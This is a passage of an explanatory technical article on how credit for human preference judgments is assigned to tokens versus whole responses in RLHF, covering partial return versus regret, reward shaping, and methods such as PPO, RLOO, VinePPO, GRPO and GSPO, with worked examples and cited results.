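# Sequence-level and token-level credit in language-model preference comparisons

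## What are people asked to compare, and what could their choices measure?

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In its longest stage of training, it learns to predict the next token of text that comes mostly from the web. The model gains a great deal of knowledge this way, but it doesn't reliably answer questions. When asked for the capital of France, for example, it may continue with a question about the capital of Germany. Developers therefore train it further, and one standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people choose between responses and training makes responses like the chosen ones more likely.

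RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and it is now one part of a longer process. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides that process into fine-tuning on instructions, fine-tuning on preferences, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Choices between responses belong to the preference stage. AI models now make many of these choices instead of people, but the form of the task has stayed the same.

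### One prompt, two responses, one choice

An annotator reads a prompt and two complete responses, then picks the better one. That choice is a response-level label, a single judgment comparing the responses as wholes. Suppose one response explains a tax rule correctly for four paragraphs but gets a date wrong in the fifth. If the annotator picks the other response, the label counts against all five paragraphs equally because it doesn't single out the date.

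Preference datasets differ in how their comparisons are collected. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset from Nvidia, two different models answered each prompt, and three to five people independently judged each pair. If the prompt was a longer conversation, they judged only the last turn. Nvidia then kept the three judgments that agreed most, averaged them and rounded the result. Annotators often have more than two options. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without ties, though developers commonly reduce these answers to a win or loss before training. Some projects ask annotators to rank several responses, which gives one comparison for each pair, so a ranking of four gives six comparisons.

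The usual reason for asking people to compare answers, rather than to write a perfect answer or give a grade, is that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. But a comparison gives only a relative judgment, so both responses may be wrong and the preferred one merely less bad.

### From choices to a trained model

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set a pattern that later projects built on. They worked at OpenAI with 40 contractors and used a three-step procedure.

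Training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the language model GPT-3 learned to imitate responses that contractors had written, on about 13,000 prompts. The team then used the comparisons, on 33,000 prompts, to train an explicit reward model, a language model with an added output that gives one score to a complete response. Finally, the fine-tuned model wrote responses to 31,000 prompts without any human labels, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the fine-tuned model to earn higher scores. Contractors preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter version trained this way to that of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

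A reward model is only a stand-in for the people whose choices it learned from, and a model that chases its score too hard can end up with text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore add a penalty for straying from a reference model, usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ (the rule for choosing what to write, which here is the language model itself) that maximizes

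$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $r(x,y)$ is its score. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, optimizes the same objective directly from the response-level labels, without a separate reward model.

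### Writing as a series of decisions

Individual tokens do not appear in that objective. The prompt is the situation, and the whole response is a single action that receives one score and ends the episode. In reinforcement learning, this kind of one-step problem is called a contextual bandit.

But a model writes its response one token at a time. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, describe this as a sequential decision process at the level of tokens. The state is the prefix, meaning the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. Each transition appends that token to the prefix, so transitions are deterministic and any randomness lies in how the model picks its tokens. The episode starts at the prompt and ends when the model emits an end-of-sequence token, after which it can earn no more reward. Rafailov and colleagues point out an oddity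 in the usual pipeline, which trains the reward model as if for a bandit and then runs PPO token by token.

One toy example can illustrate all the standard quantities that the token-level view introduces. The prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" A grader gives 1 point to a response that answers correctly, 0.6 to one that answers incorrectly and then corrects itself, and 0 to one that stays wrong. The grader assigns these points at the end-of-sequence token and gives every other token 0.

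- The reward $r(s,a)$ is what a single action $a$ earns in a state $s$. The token "Canberra" earns 0, and the end-of-sequence token after "The capital is Canberra" earns 1.
- The return is the sum of the rewards from some point to the end of the episode. The full response "The capital is Canberra" has a return of 1.
- The value $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the return to expect from a state if policy $\pi$ does the rest of the writing. For a model that continues "The capital is" with "Canberra" half the time and otherwise with an uncorrected "Sydney", the value of that prefix is 0.5. The optimal value $V^*(s)$ supposes the best possible writing from there on, and for this prefix it is 1.
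- The Q-function $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return to expect after taking a particular action and then writing as well as possible. For "Sydney" it is 0.6, since the best thing left to do is to admit the mistake.
- The optimal advantage is the difference $A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$. It is 0 for "Canberra" and −0.4 for "Sydney". It can never be positive, because no action beats the best one.

In this example, the reward comes only when the response is finished, so "Sydney" and "Canberra" both earn zero reward, but the advantage drops at the word where the response went wrong.

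### Two things a choice could measure

Annotators report none of these quantities. They report choices, and getting from choices back to numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which each item has a score and the chance of preferring one item depends on the difference between the scores:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{\,\mathrm{score}(A)}}{e^{\,\mathrm{score}(A)}+e^{\,\mathrm{score}(B)}}=\sigma\big(\mathrm{score}(A)-\mathrm{score}(B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

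Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two raises it to about 88%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change these probabilities. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

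The formula works with any score at all, so someone has to decide what the score is. The common answer is partial return, the sum of the rewards earned inside the stretch of behavior under comparison (the literature calls such a stretch a segment):

$$\mathrm{score}(A)=\sum_t r(s_t,a_t).$$

Most of the literature still makes this assumption, as Assmus, Zhang and Ying observe in *SP3O* (2026). Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed a different score. They suggested that people judge a segment by its regret, that is, by how much the choices in it lowered the best return that was achievable. Regret is the negated sum of the optimal advantages, and since people like less of it, the score is negated regret:

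$$\mathrm{score}(A)=-\mathrm{regret}(A)=\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t).$$

When transitions are deterministic, the two scores have a simple relation. The Q-value of an action is then its reward plus the optimal value of the state it leads to. Put that into the sum, and the values of all the intermediate states cancel, which leaves

$$\mathrm{regret}=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\Big(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big).$$

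In the talk *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks*, Knox describes regret as the best return available at the start of a segment minus the best return available given that the segment has happened. The second amount is the segment's partial return, meaning what it earned, plus the best return that can still follow. Regret therefore depends on the partial return and on where the segment began and ended.

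For short segments of behavior, partial return (the sum of the rewards in a segment) can miss a large difference in quality. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal and loses one point per step. Two segments of two steps each have a partial return of −2, so a person judging by partial return should be indifferent between them, even though the agent takes two optimal steps in one and two steps in the wrong direction in the other.

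If a segment starts $n$ steps from the goal, the best possible return from its start is $-n$. Two good steps leave $n-2$ steps to go, so the best total is still $-2-(n-2)=-n$ and the regret is 0. Two steps away from the goal leave $n+2$ to go, so the best total falls to $-2-(n+2)=-n-4$ and the regret is 4. For that difference, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the good segment about a 98% chance of winning, and most readers would presumably pick it too.

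Partial return can be higher for the worse segment. In another example from Knox and colleagues, one clip shows a car speeding toward a brick wall and ends just before the crash, while another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because the scrape lowers the second clip's return, and the crash into the wall happens too late to be counted.

These examples are constructed, but there is also evidence from real choices. Knox and colleagues taught 50 people a grid-world driving game and collected 1,812 of their choices between short drives. Regret predicted these choices somewhat better than partial return did. Its average prediction error (cross-entropy) was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for pure guessing.

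Assmus and colleagues object that people who do not know the optimal policy cannot meaningfully estimate a segment's regret, which is how far it falls short of that policy. They propose a compromise in which people add to the rewards they see a rough guess at how the agent shown would continue. The objection has some force for a long legal memo or a difficult proof, where an annotator may have no idea what the best response looks like. It is less damaging to the driving study, in which regret came out ahead even though the designers deliberately made the best route hard to work out from most squares.

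People may also have no single fixed score in mind when they compare segments, and what their choices measure depends partly on how the question is put. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of driving game and found that they could push choices toward either score. Subjects who saw each segment's regret on the screen chose more in line with regret, and those who saw its partial return chose more in line with partial return, although nobody had told them to use the numbers. Teaching subjects to apply one of the scores also worked within the game, but only the training in partial return carried over to a different game, perhaps because regret is tiring to compute. Rewording the question helped only in some settings.

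All of this evidence comes from short segments of behavior in games. An annotator of language-model output usually compares two finished responses to one prompt. In that case, partial return (the summed reward of each response) and regret (how far its decisions fell short of the best ones) predict the same choices, but what the learned numbers mean to a developer still depends on which of the two the choices measure. It also remains to be decided how much of the annotator's single verdict to assign to each token, since the model made hundreds of separate decisions.

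## Do partial return and regret disagree about whole responses to one prompt?

No, partial return and regret give exactly the same choice probabilities for two complete responses to the same prompt. Knox and colleagues noted this in one sentence, as a special case, when they proposed the regret score in 2022, but most preference data for language models consists of such pairs.

### The proof

With deterministic transitions, regret is the optimal value of the starting state, minus the partial return, minus the optimal value of the end state. After a complete response there is nothing left to earn, so the end state has a value of 0. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, with return $R(y)$, this leaves

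$$\mathrm{regret}(y)=V^*(x)-R(y).$$

Now take two responses to the same prompt and subtract their scores under the regret model:

$$-\mathrm{regret}(y_1)+\mathrm{regret}(y_2)=\big(R(y_1)-V^*(x)\big)-\big(R(y_2)-V^*(x)\big)=R(y_1)-R(y_2).$$

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so it gives the same probability for both.

In the example about Australia's capital, the correct answer has a return of 1, the corrected mistake 0.6 and the uncorrected mistake 0. The best possible return is 1, so their regrets are 0, 0.4 and 1. The correct answer beats the corrected mistake by 0.4 on either score, so the formula gives it the same chance of winning, about 60%.

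### Which comparisons meet the conditions

The proof relies on both responses starting from the same state, on deterministic transitions, and on both responses ending in terminal states.

In ordinary chat comparisons, both responses answer the same prompt by design. If the prompts differed, the difference between their optimal values would stay in the formula. Suppose one response earns 0.5 on a question where the maximum is 0.5, and another earns 0.8 on a question where the maximum is 1. The second response has the higher return, but the first has the lower regret (0 against 0.2).

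Text written without outside input also has deterministic transitions, since chance enters only in the choice of token. If a model gives "Canberra" a 95% chance and draws "Sydney" anyway, the draw counts as a bad decision under regret, like any other. The two scores would differ because of luck that comes after the decision, as in Knox and colleagues' example of buying a lottery ticket, which is usually a mistake even when the ticket wins. There is no such luck when a model writes without outside input, but there might be when it calls a search engine or waits for a user's reply.

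The responses must also be complete, and nothing that matters may follow them. A single answer that ends with an end-of-sequence token meets these conditions, at least if the task ends there. Truncated answers do not, and neither do turns in the middle of a conversation if later turns matter.

When two unfinished behaviors start from the same state, the value of that state still cancels, but each behavior's score keeps the value of the state where it stopped. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose one such score, bootstrapped return, which adds the rewards so far to those the person believes will follow. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also study the change in expected return, which subtracts the value of the starting state too. Ordinary chat comparisons pair finished responses to one prompt, so they can't distinguish either score from partial return,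 because all three make the same predictions there. The compromise that Assmus and colleagues favor also makes those predictions, apart from the error it allows in people's guesses about the future.

The driving-game experiments could separate partial return from regret because most of the drives were unfinished. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used 500 pairs of drives in two of their experiments. Each drive lasted at most three moves, and only 72 of the pairs had one drive that ended early, at the destination or in a collision with a sheep. The same experiment with complete answers to a shared prompt would not separate the two scores, however many annotators took part.

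### The same totals with different credit

A small language with two tokens, a and b, shows what the equality does not determine. Every response is two tokens long, so the second token also ends the response. At the second token, a grader gives 2 points to aa, 0 to ab, and 1 each to ba and bb.

The best return available from the prompt is 2. It stays at 2 if the first token is a but drops to 1 if the first token is b, so opening with b has an optimal advantage of −1. After a, writing b has an advantage of −2 because it reduces the best possible return from 2 to 0. After b, both tokens lead to the same score, so each has an advantage of 0.

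| Response | Rewards of the two tokens | Return | Optimal advantages of the two tokens | Summed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0, 2 | 2 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| ab | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, −2 | −2 |
| ba | 0, 1 | 1 | −1, 0 | −1 |
| bb | 0, 1 | 1 | −1, 0 | −1 |

Each response's summed advantage is its return minus 2, so the difference between any two responses is the same on either score. On both scores, aa beats ba about 73% of the time, ba beats ab about 73% of the time, and ba and bb each win half the time.

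But rewards and advantages assign credit to different tokens. The response ba received its one point of reward at the second token, but its only mistake was the first token. Neither token in ab got any reward, so the rewards alone don't show where it went wrong. The advantages assign the whole loss to the second token.

### Why choices cannot locate the reward

Rewards and optimal advantages are two of infinitely many ways to spread the same totals over tokens. The general recipe is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Pick any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, with the value 0 at terminal states. Then replace each reward by

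$$r'(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t).$$

This never changes which policy is best. When the new rewards are summed over a complete response, every potential between the start and the end appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Only the one at the prompt survives:

$$\sum_t r'(s_t,a_t)=R(y)-\Phi(x).$$

The totals for all responses to the same prompt shift by the same amount, which is zero if $\Phi(x)$ is 0, so the shift cancels in the comparison.

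Using the optimal value $V^*$ as the potential turns the rewards in the table into the advantages beside them. Other potentials give less sensible results. For example, if $\Phi$ is 5 after an opening a and 0 everywhere else, the two tokens of aa get rewards of 5 and −3, and the two tokens of ab get 5 and −5. The totals are still 2 and 0, so someone who sees only choices between whole responses couldn't rule out these rewards.

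A prefix of a text can arise in only one way, by writing its tokens in order. We can therefore assign any reward to each token before the last, then set the last token's reward so that the response's total stays the same. Any such assignment is a shaping of the original rewards.

More data would not determine where reward is placed within a trajectory. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out what a learner could infer from infinitely many comparisons of whole trajectories, assuming people choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts from the returns. Shaping remains undetermined, as do the rewards of transitions that can never occur. They also show that learning the exact return of every trajectory would leave the placement of reward just as open, so replacing choices with precise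 grades would not settle it.

The theorem allows comparisons between trajectories with different starting points, which forces the potential to be equal at all of those points. Chat annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so an additional constant remains undetermined for each prompt.

Comparing whole responses removes one ambiguity because their lengths usually differ. For segments of equal length, Knox and colleagues note that adding the same constant to every step's reward changes no choice, although it can change which policy is best. (In a maze that deducts a point per step, a large enough bonus per step makes it better never to reach the exit.) With whole responses, a hidden bonus of 0.01 per token would give a 300-token response a lead of 2 over an otherwise equal 100-token response, and the longer one would win about 88% of the time. Choices can therefore reveal a reward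 for length, but they still can't show at which tokens the model earned it.

The optimal advantages, unlike the rewards, depend only on the totals. Opening with b has an advantage of −1 because the best total after it is 1 instead of 2, wherever the grader assigns the points. Whole-response choices therefore determine the advantages in principle, but recovering them would require knowing the best way to finish every prefix, which no dataset contains.

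### Comparing only the first tokens

If the annotator sees only the opening token of each response, both a and b have a partial return of 0, so a person judging by partial return would have no preference. A person judging by regret would choose a about 73% of the time, because no continuation of b's opening token can produce the best response.

If people judge by partial return, comparisons of fragments can also reveal where the reward was earned. If the grader gave 5 points for an opening a, these people would choose it over b about 99% of the time instead of half the time. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons covering all possible fragments remove all uncertainty about shaping. If people judge by regret, however, they would choose a over b 73% of the time wherever the points were given, because shaping leaves optimal advantages unchanged. Even unlimited comparisons of fragments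 would then reveal only the advantages.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) also base their case for regret on unfinished text. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, they argue that people who read part of a chain of reasoning imagine how it will continue and compare it with what the writer could have done instead. This is plausible, and partial return does not account for it. But it gives no reason to expect partial return and regret to disagree about finished responses, and the paper's mathematics experiments compared whole solutions, one correct and one incorrect.

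Their training method can still behave differently on such pairs, because it uses a different definition of regret. Ordinary regret assumes the best possible continuation after each token. Kim and colleagues use the continuation to be expected from $\mu$, the policy that wrote the response. Leaving aside the penalty for straying from the reference model, the regret of a complete response then becomes

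$$V^*(x)-R(y)+\sum_{t\ge 1}\big(V^*(s_t)-V^{\mu}(s_t)\big),$$

where the sum runs over the unfinished prefixes after the prompt. The added terms measure how much the writer could be expected to lose from each prefix onward, and they do not cancel.

In the two-token language, a writer that picks its tokens by coin toss can expect 1 point after an opening a, although 2 are possible. After an opening b it can expect 1, which is also the maximum. The response aa then has a regret of 0 + 1 = 1, and ba has a regret of 1 + 0 = 1. This version of regret predicts an even split between the two responses, whereas ordinary regret and partial return both predict 73 to 27. Kim and colleagues report better results than DPO, but those results can't support ordinary regret over partial return, since the two make identical predictions for whole responses to the same prompt.

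### How to read and use the learned function

The same code fits a function to response-level labels whether people judge by partial return or by regret. Knox and colleagues (2023) apply this point to the reward models behind ChatGPT and similar systems. Developers call the model's output a reward, but if people judge by regret, it estimates the optimal advantage. As long as the whole response counts as one action, the response with the highest score is best under either interpretation.

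The distinction between rewards and advantages starts to matter when a model uses a learned function to choose each token. An optimal advantage already takes the future into account, so the model can pick the token with the highest advantage at each step. In the two-token language, this produces aa and earns 2 points. If the model instead picks the token with the highest grader reward, both opening tokens earn 0, so it chooses between them at random and averages 1.5 points. To use rewards properly, it must first work out what each prefix is worth.

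The opposite confusion does less harm. Knox and colleagues prove that if a developer mistakes exact optimal advantages for rewards and runs reinforcement learning on them, the best policies stay the same. The extra training is unnecessary, because the advantages already showed which token to choose. Rafailov and colleagues interpret DPO as committing from the start to one way of assigning credit, in which each token receives a soft advantage (an advantage that accounts for the penalty for departing from the reference model).

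The distinction between return and regret matters when comparing scores across prompts. If a question has no good answer, the best possible reply has zero regret but may still have a low return. A developer who reads scores as returns might conclude that the model handles the question badly, while one who reads them as negated regret might conclude that it can't do any better. Labels that only compare responses to the same prompt support neither conclusion, because adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change the probability of any choice.

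## Where does credit go when a reward model scores the whole response?

People's choices between whole responses do not determine where in a response the reward arises, so developers have to decide where to put it. With an explicit reward model, they put the whole score on the last token. Any finer division of credit has to come from the training algorithm, and many current algorithms give every token in a response the same credit.

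### One score at the last token

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers that also reflects the tokens before it. In the usual design of an explicit reward model, as Lambert describes it, a small added layer reads the list at the last token and turns it into the score. The last token is the natural place to read because only its list can reflect the entire response. For each labeled pair, training lowers the loss

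$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two points. It contains no term for any single token.

A reward model can score half a response, but training on complete responses gives no reason to trust that score. Lambert warns that scores become unpredictable when a length limit cuts responses off. A common remedy is to score only responses that end with the end-of-sequence token and give the others a fixed penalty.

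This setup matches a contextual bandit in which the whole response is one action. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, attribute the match to giving the reward only after the full sequence and setting the discount factor to 1. A discount factor below 1 shrinks a reward for every step of delay. At 0.99, the first token of a 300-token response would get credit for only about 5% of the final score. Lambert sees no principled reason for such a reduction, since the score applies to the whole response.

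### Training with PPO, step by step

PPO takes the same score and treats writing as a series of token decisions. In each round, the current model writes responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores each one. Every token then receives a reward:

$$r_t=-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}+\begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{at the last token}\\ 0 & \text{at every other token.}\end{cases}$$

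The first term penalizes the current model for diverging from the reference model. If the current model assigns a token twice the probability that the reference model does, the penalty for writing that token is about 0.69β. Over a whole response, these penalties add up to β times the log ratio of the two models' probabilities for that response, and the average of that log ratio is the KL divergence in the training objective. Before the last token, the penalty is the only reward, and it does not measure the quality of the writing.

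PPO assigns finer credit using a value network, a second model that predicts, at each prefix, how much reward is still to come if the current model finishes the response. Developers often initialize it from the reward model. They then train it to match the reward that the sampled responses received after each prefix.

The predictions give each token an advantage. This advantage compares the token with what the current model would do on average, so it can be positive, unlike the optimal advantage. In the earlier example, "The capital is" had a value of 0.5 for a model that never corrects "Sydney". Ignoring the penalty, writing "Canberra" raises the value to 1, an advantage of 0.5, and writing "Sydney" lowers it to 0, an advantage of −0.5.

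A setting called λ (lambda) controls how PPO computes advantages. At λ = 0, a token's advantage is its own reward plus the change in predicted value from one prefix to the next. If the model always opens with "The capital is", those three words get zero advantage and "Canberra" gets the full 0.5. At λ = 1, each token's advantage is the final score minus the prediction made just before it, so all four words of the correct answer get 0.5, although the first three made no difference. Using λ = 0 is more precise if the value network is right, but a wrong prediction gives credit to the wrong token. At λ = 1, wrong predictions add noise but don't push training in a wrong direction on average.

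Finally, PPO makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. It usually updates the model several times on the same batch, so the model comes to differ from the one that generated the responses. To correct for this, PPO multiplies each token's advantage by an importance ratio, which is the token's current probability divided by its probability when it was generated. Clipping stops a token from contributing to the update once this ratio has moved far enough in the desired direction, for example above 1.2 for a token with a positive advantage.

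This mix of a bandit reward and token-by-token optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues call a contradiction, doesn't make the objective wrong, because any placement of the reward that gives each response the same total has the same best policy. But placing the whole score on the last token makes learning harder, because the value network has to learn which prefixes lead to high scores without any score on the earlier tokens.

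### When the two views give the same gradient

For the simplest training method, it makes no difference whether the action is a token or a whole response. REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, samples a response and changes the model's parameters $\theta$ to make that response more likely, in proportion to its reward. If the response is the action, the gradient (the direction of change that raises the expected reward fastest) is

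$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t).$$

Substituting the sum gives

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

If each token is an action, REINFORCE weights it by $G_t$, the sum of the rewards from that token onward:

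$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t G_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

When the only reward comes at the end and there is no discount, $G_t=R(y)$ at every token. The two formulas then agree for every sampled response, not only on average.

With a penalty at each token, the token-level and response-level versions agree only on average. For each token, the token-level version leaves out the penalties on earlier tokens, while the response-level version counts them. A token can't affect earlier penalties, so the difference averages to zero, but it changes the noise in each estimate.

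A model can learn much about particular tokens even when every token in a response gets equal credit, because training averages over many responses. In the two-token language, aa earned 2 points, ab earned 0, and ba and bb earned 1 each. A model that picks tokens by coin toss averages 1 point, so suppose training credits each token with its response's points minus 1. Both tokens of aa get +1, both tokens of ab get −1, and the tokens of ba and bb get 0. Over many samples, an opening a gets +1 as often as −1, so its credit averages 0. After that opening, a second a always gets +1 and a b always gets −1. These averages equal the tokens' advantages for the coin-tossing model.

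If one token out of a thousand decides the outcome, the other 999 receive the same credit as that token, and their undeserved credit cancels out only when averaged over many responses. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this need for many samples as one reason credit assignment remains an active research problem for reasoning models.

The response view and the token view give different gradient estimates once developers add the usual refinements. One refinement is a baseline, a reference level subtracted from the reward, like the 1 point above. Any baseline that depends only on the prefix leaves the average gradient unchanged, but the response view allows one baseline per prompt and the token view allows one per prefix, so their estimates differ in noise. A value network with λ below 1 changes the average gradient, because its predictions replace part of the actual outcome.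 Importance ratios and clipping also change the gradient, and their effects differ depending on whether they are applied to tokens or to whole responses.

### Simpler methods against PPO

By early 2024, PPO was the standard method for RLHF. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues at Cohere (2024) questioned whether its complexity was necessary. They argued that modeling partial completions is unnecessary when only finished ones earn a real reward. Since transitions are deterministic, the problem then reduces to a bandit problem. They also argued that language models have little need for a value network, which is meant to reduce noise in the gradient, because a pretrained model already keeps that noise low by concentrating its probability on a few sensible tokens.

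"Back to Basics" tested REINFORCE with a moving average of past rewards as its baseline, and a variant called REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO). RLOO samples several responses to a prompt and uses the average score of the others as the baseline for each. Suppose four answers about Australia's capital are a correct one that scores 1, one that says "Sydney" and then corrects itself, which scores 0.6, and two that say only "Sydney" and score 0. The correct answer gets 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, the self-corrected answer gets about 0.27, and the two wrong answers get about −0.53 each. Every token shares its response's credit, so "Sydney" in the self-corrected answer is rewarded with 0.27. The two wrong answers outweigh that reward here, but with few samples they might not.

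The experiments used two language models of about 7 billion parameters, Pythia and Llama, and two preference datasets, one of summaries and one of helpful and harmless dialogue. GPT-4 compared the trained models' outputs with the reference summary or the preferred reply in the dataset. The win rates, in percent, were:

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
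| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| REINFORCE with moving average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Token-level policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

The comparison most relevant to partial completions is between REINFORCE and the token-level policy gradient, which weights each token by the reward that follows it and subtracts a learned baseline. The two scored within three points of each other in every column, about what one would expect from their shared gradient. RLOO had a larger lead because it samples several responses and uses them to compute a better baseline.

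PPO's poor results therefore do not seem to come from treating tokens as actions. Ahmadian and colleagues varied λ and found that reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell steadily as lower values made PPO rely more on its value network. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did no harm.

The 32% for PPO on Llama may come from a failed run, though, since its replies averaged about 17 tokens, against 47 for REINFORCE and 61 for RLOO. The experiments also limited texts to 512 tokens. They give good evidence that short replies don't need a value network, but much weaker evidence about long chains of reasoning, where one bad step can ruin hundreds of later ones.

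### Bad value networks or useless token credit?

PPO could perform worse than simpler methods because token-level credit helps little, or because its value network assigns that credit badly. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested the second explanation on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

One study tested PPO's value network against estimates of a prefix's true value. These estimates are easy to get for text because a model can restart from any point. From each step of a solution, the researchers had the model write 256 continuations and recorded how many reached the right answer. They then took five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the value network gave its highest prediction to the best one. For most of training, it did little better than a random pick.

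A standard check would not have revealed this, because the network's predictions explained 70% to 90% of the variation in outcomes, which normally indicates a well-trained value network. Predicting which problems the model will solve is evidently easier than telling good next steps from bad ones. The errors also grew toward the end of solutions. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the network memorized typical openings and generalized poorly to the more varied text that followed.

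The ranking test is demanding, because most steps barely change the chance of success and the best of five may be only slightly better than the others. But VinePPO, the replacement that Kazemnejad and colleagues proposed, ranked the same steps well. It drops the value network, samples nine continuations from the start of each reasoning step, and uses the share that succeed as the value. If three of nine continuations succeed before a step and six of nine succeed after it, every token in that step gets an advantage of about 0.33.

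VinePPO kept PPO's other settings and reached higher test accuracy than PPO, RLOO and GRPO on both mathematics datasets, with both the 1.1-billion-parameter and the 7-billion-parameter model. GRPO, like RLOO, gives all of a response's tokens equal credit. The extra sampling made each training step up to five times slower for the smaller model and up to twice as slow for the larger. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time on the smaller model and two thirds on the larger, because it needed far fewer steps. Accuracy also rose as the number of continuations increased from one to three to nine.

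These results agree with those of Ahmadian and colleagues more than the two papers' conclusions suggest. PPO's learned value network did poorly in both. VinePPO adds that accurate credit within a response helps, at least for multi-step mathematics with checkable answers. Neither study tried sampled continuations with a reward model trained on people's choices. With such a model, the continuations would show which steps raise its score, and any flaws in that score would carry over to the credit each step receives.

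### Group methods and the return of the bandit

Most of the field dropped the value network instead of repairing it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and used for its reasoning model R1, samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Every token in response $i$ gets the advantage $A_i$. Lambert shows that without the division by the standard deviation, $A_i$ is RLOO's advantage up to a constant factor. The division gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all the responses succeed or nearly all fail. That can be useful when one response in sixteen solves a hard problem, but it also amplifies small differences on easy problems.

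GRPO's original form also divides each response's contribution by its length. Tokens within a response still get equal credit, but the amount per token shrinks as the response gets longer, so long wrong answers are penalized less per token than short ones. With an advantage of −1, each token of a 100-token wrong answer gets −0.01, while each token of a 1,000-token wrong answer gets −0.001.

GRPO thus assigns credit as a bandit method would, but it keeps PPO's importance ratio for each token. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that this ratio is not quite the right correction, because the updated model differs from the old one both in how likely it is to write a given token and in how likely it is to reach that point in the text. The exact correction multiplies the token's ratio by the ratios of all earlier tokens, which GRPO leaves out.

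The exact correction is hard to use because it multiplies the probability ratios of all the tokens in a response. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the product is about 21,000. If each has become 1% less likely, it is about 0.00004. A few responses would then dominate the update.

### Should the ratio belong to the token or the response?

In July 2025, the Qwen team at Alibaba proposed moving the ratio to the level of the response. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argued that the unit of optimization should match the unit of reward. Their method, GSPO, uses the geometric mean of the token ratios:

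$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|},$$

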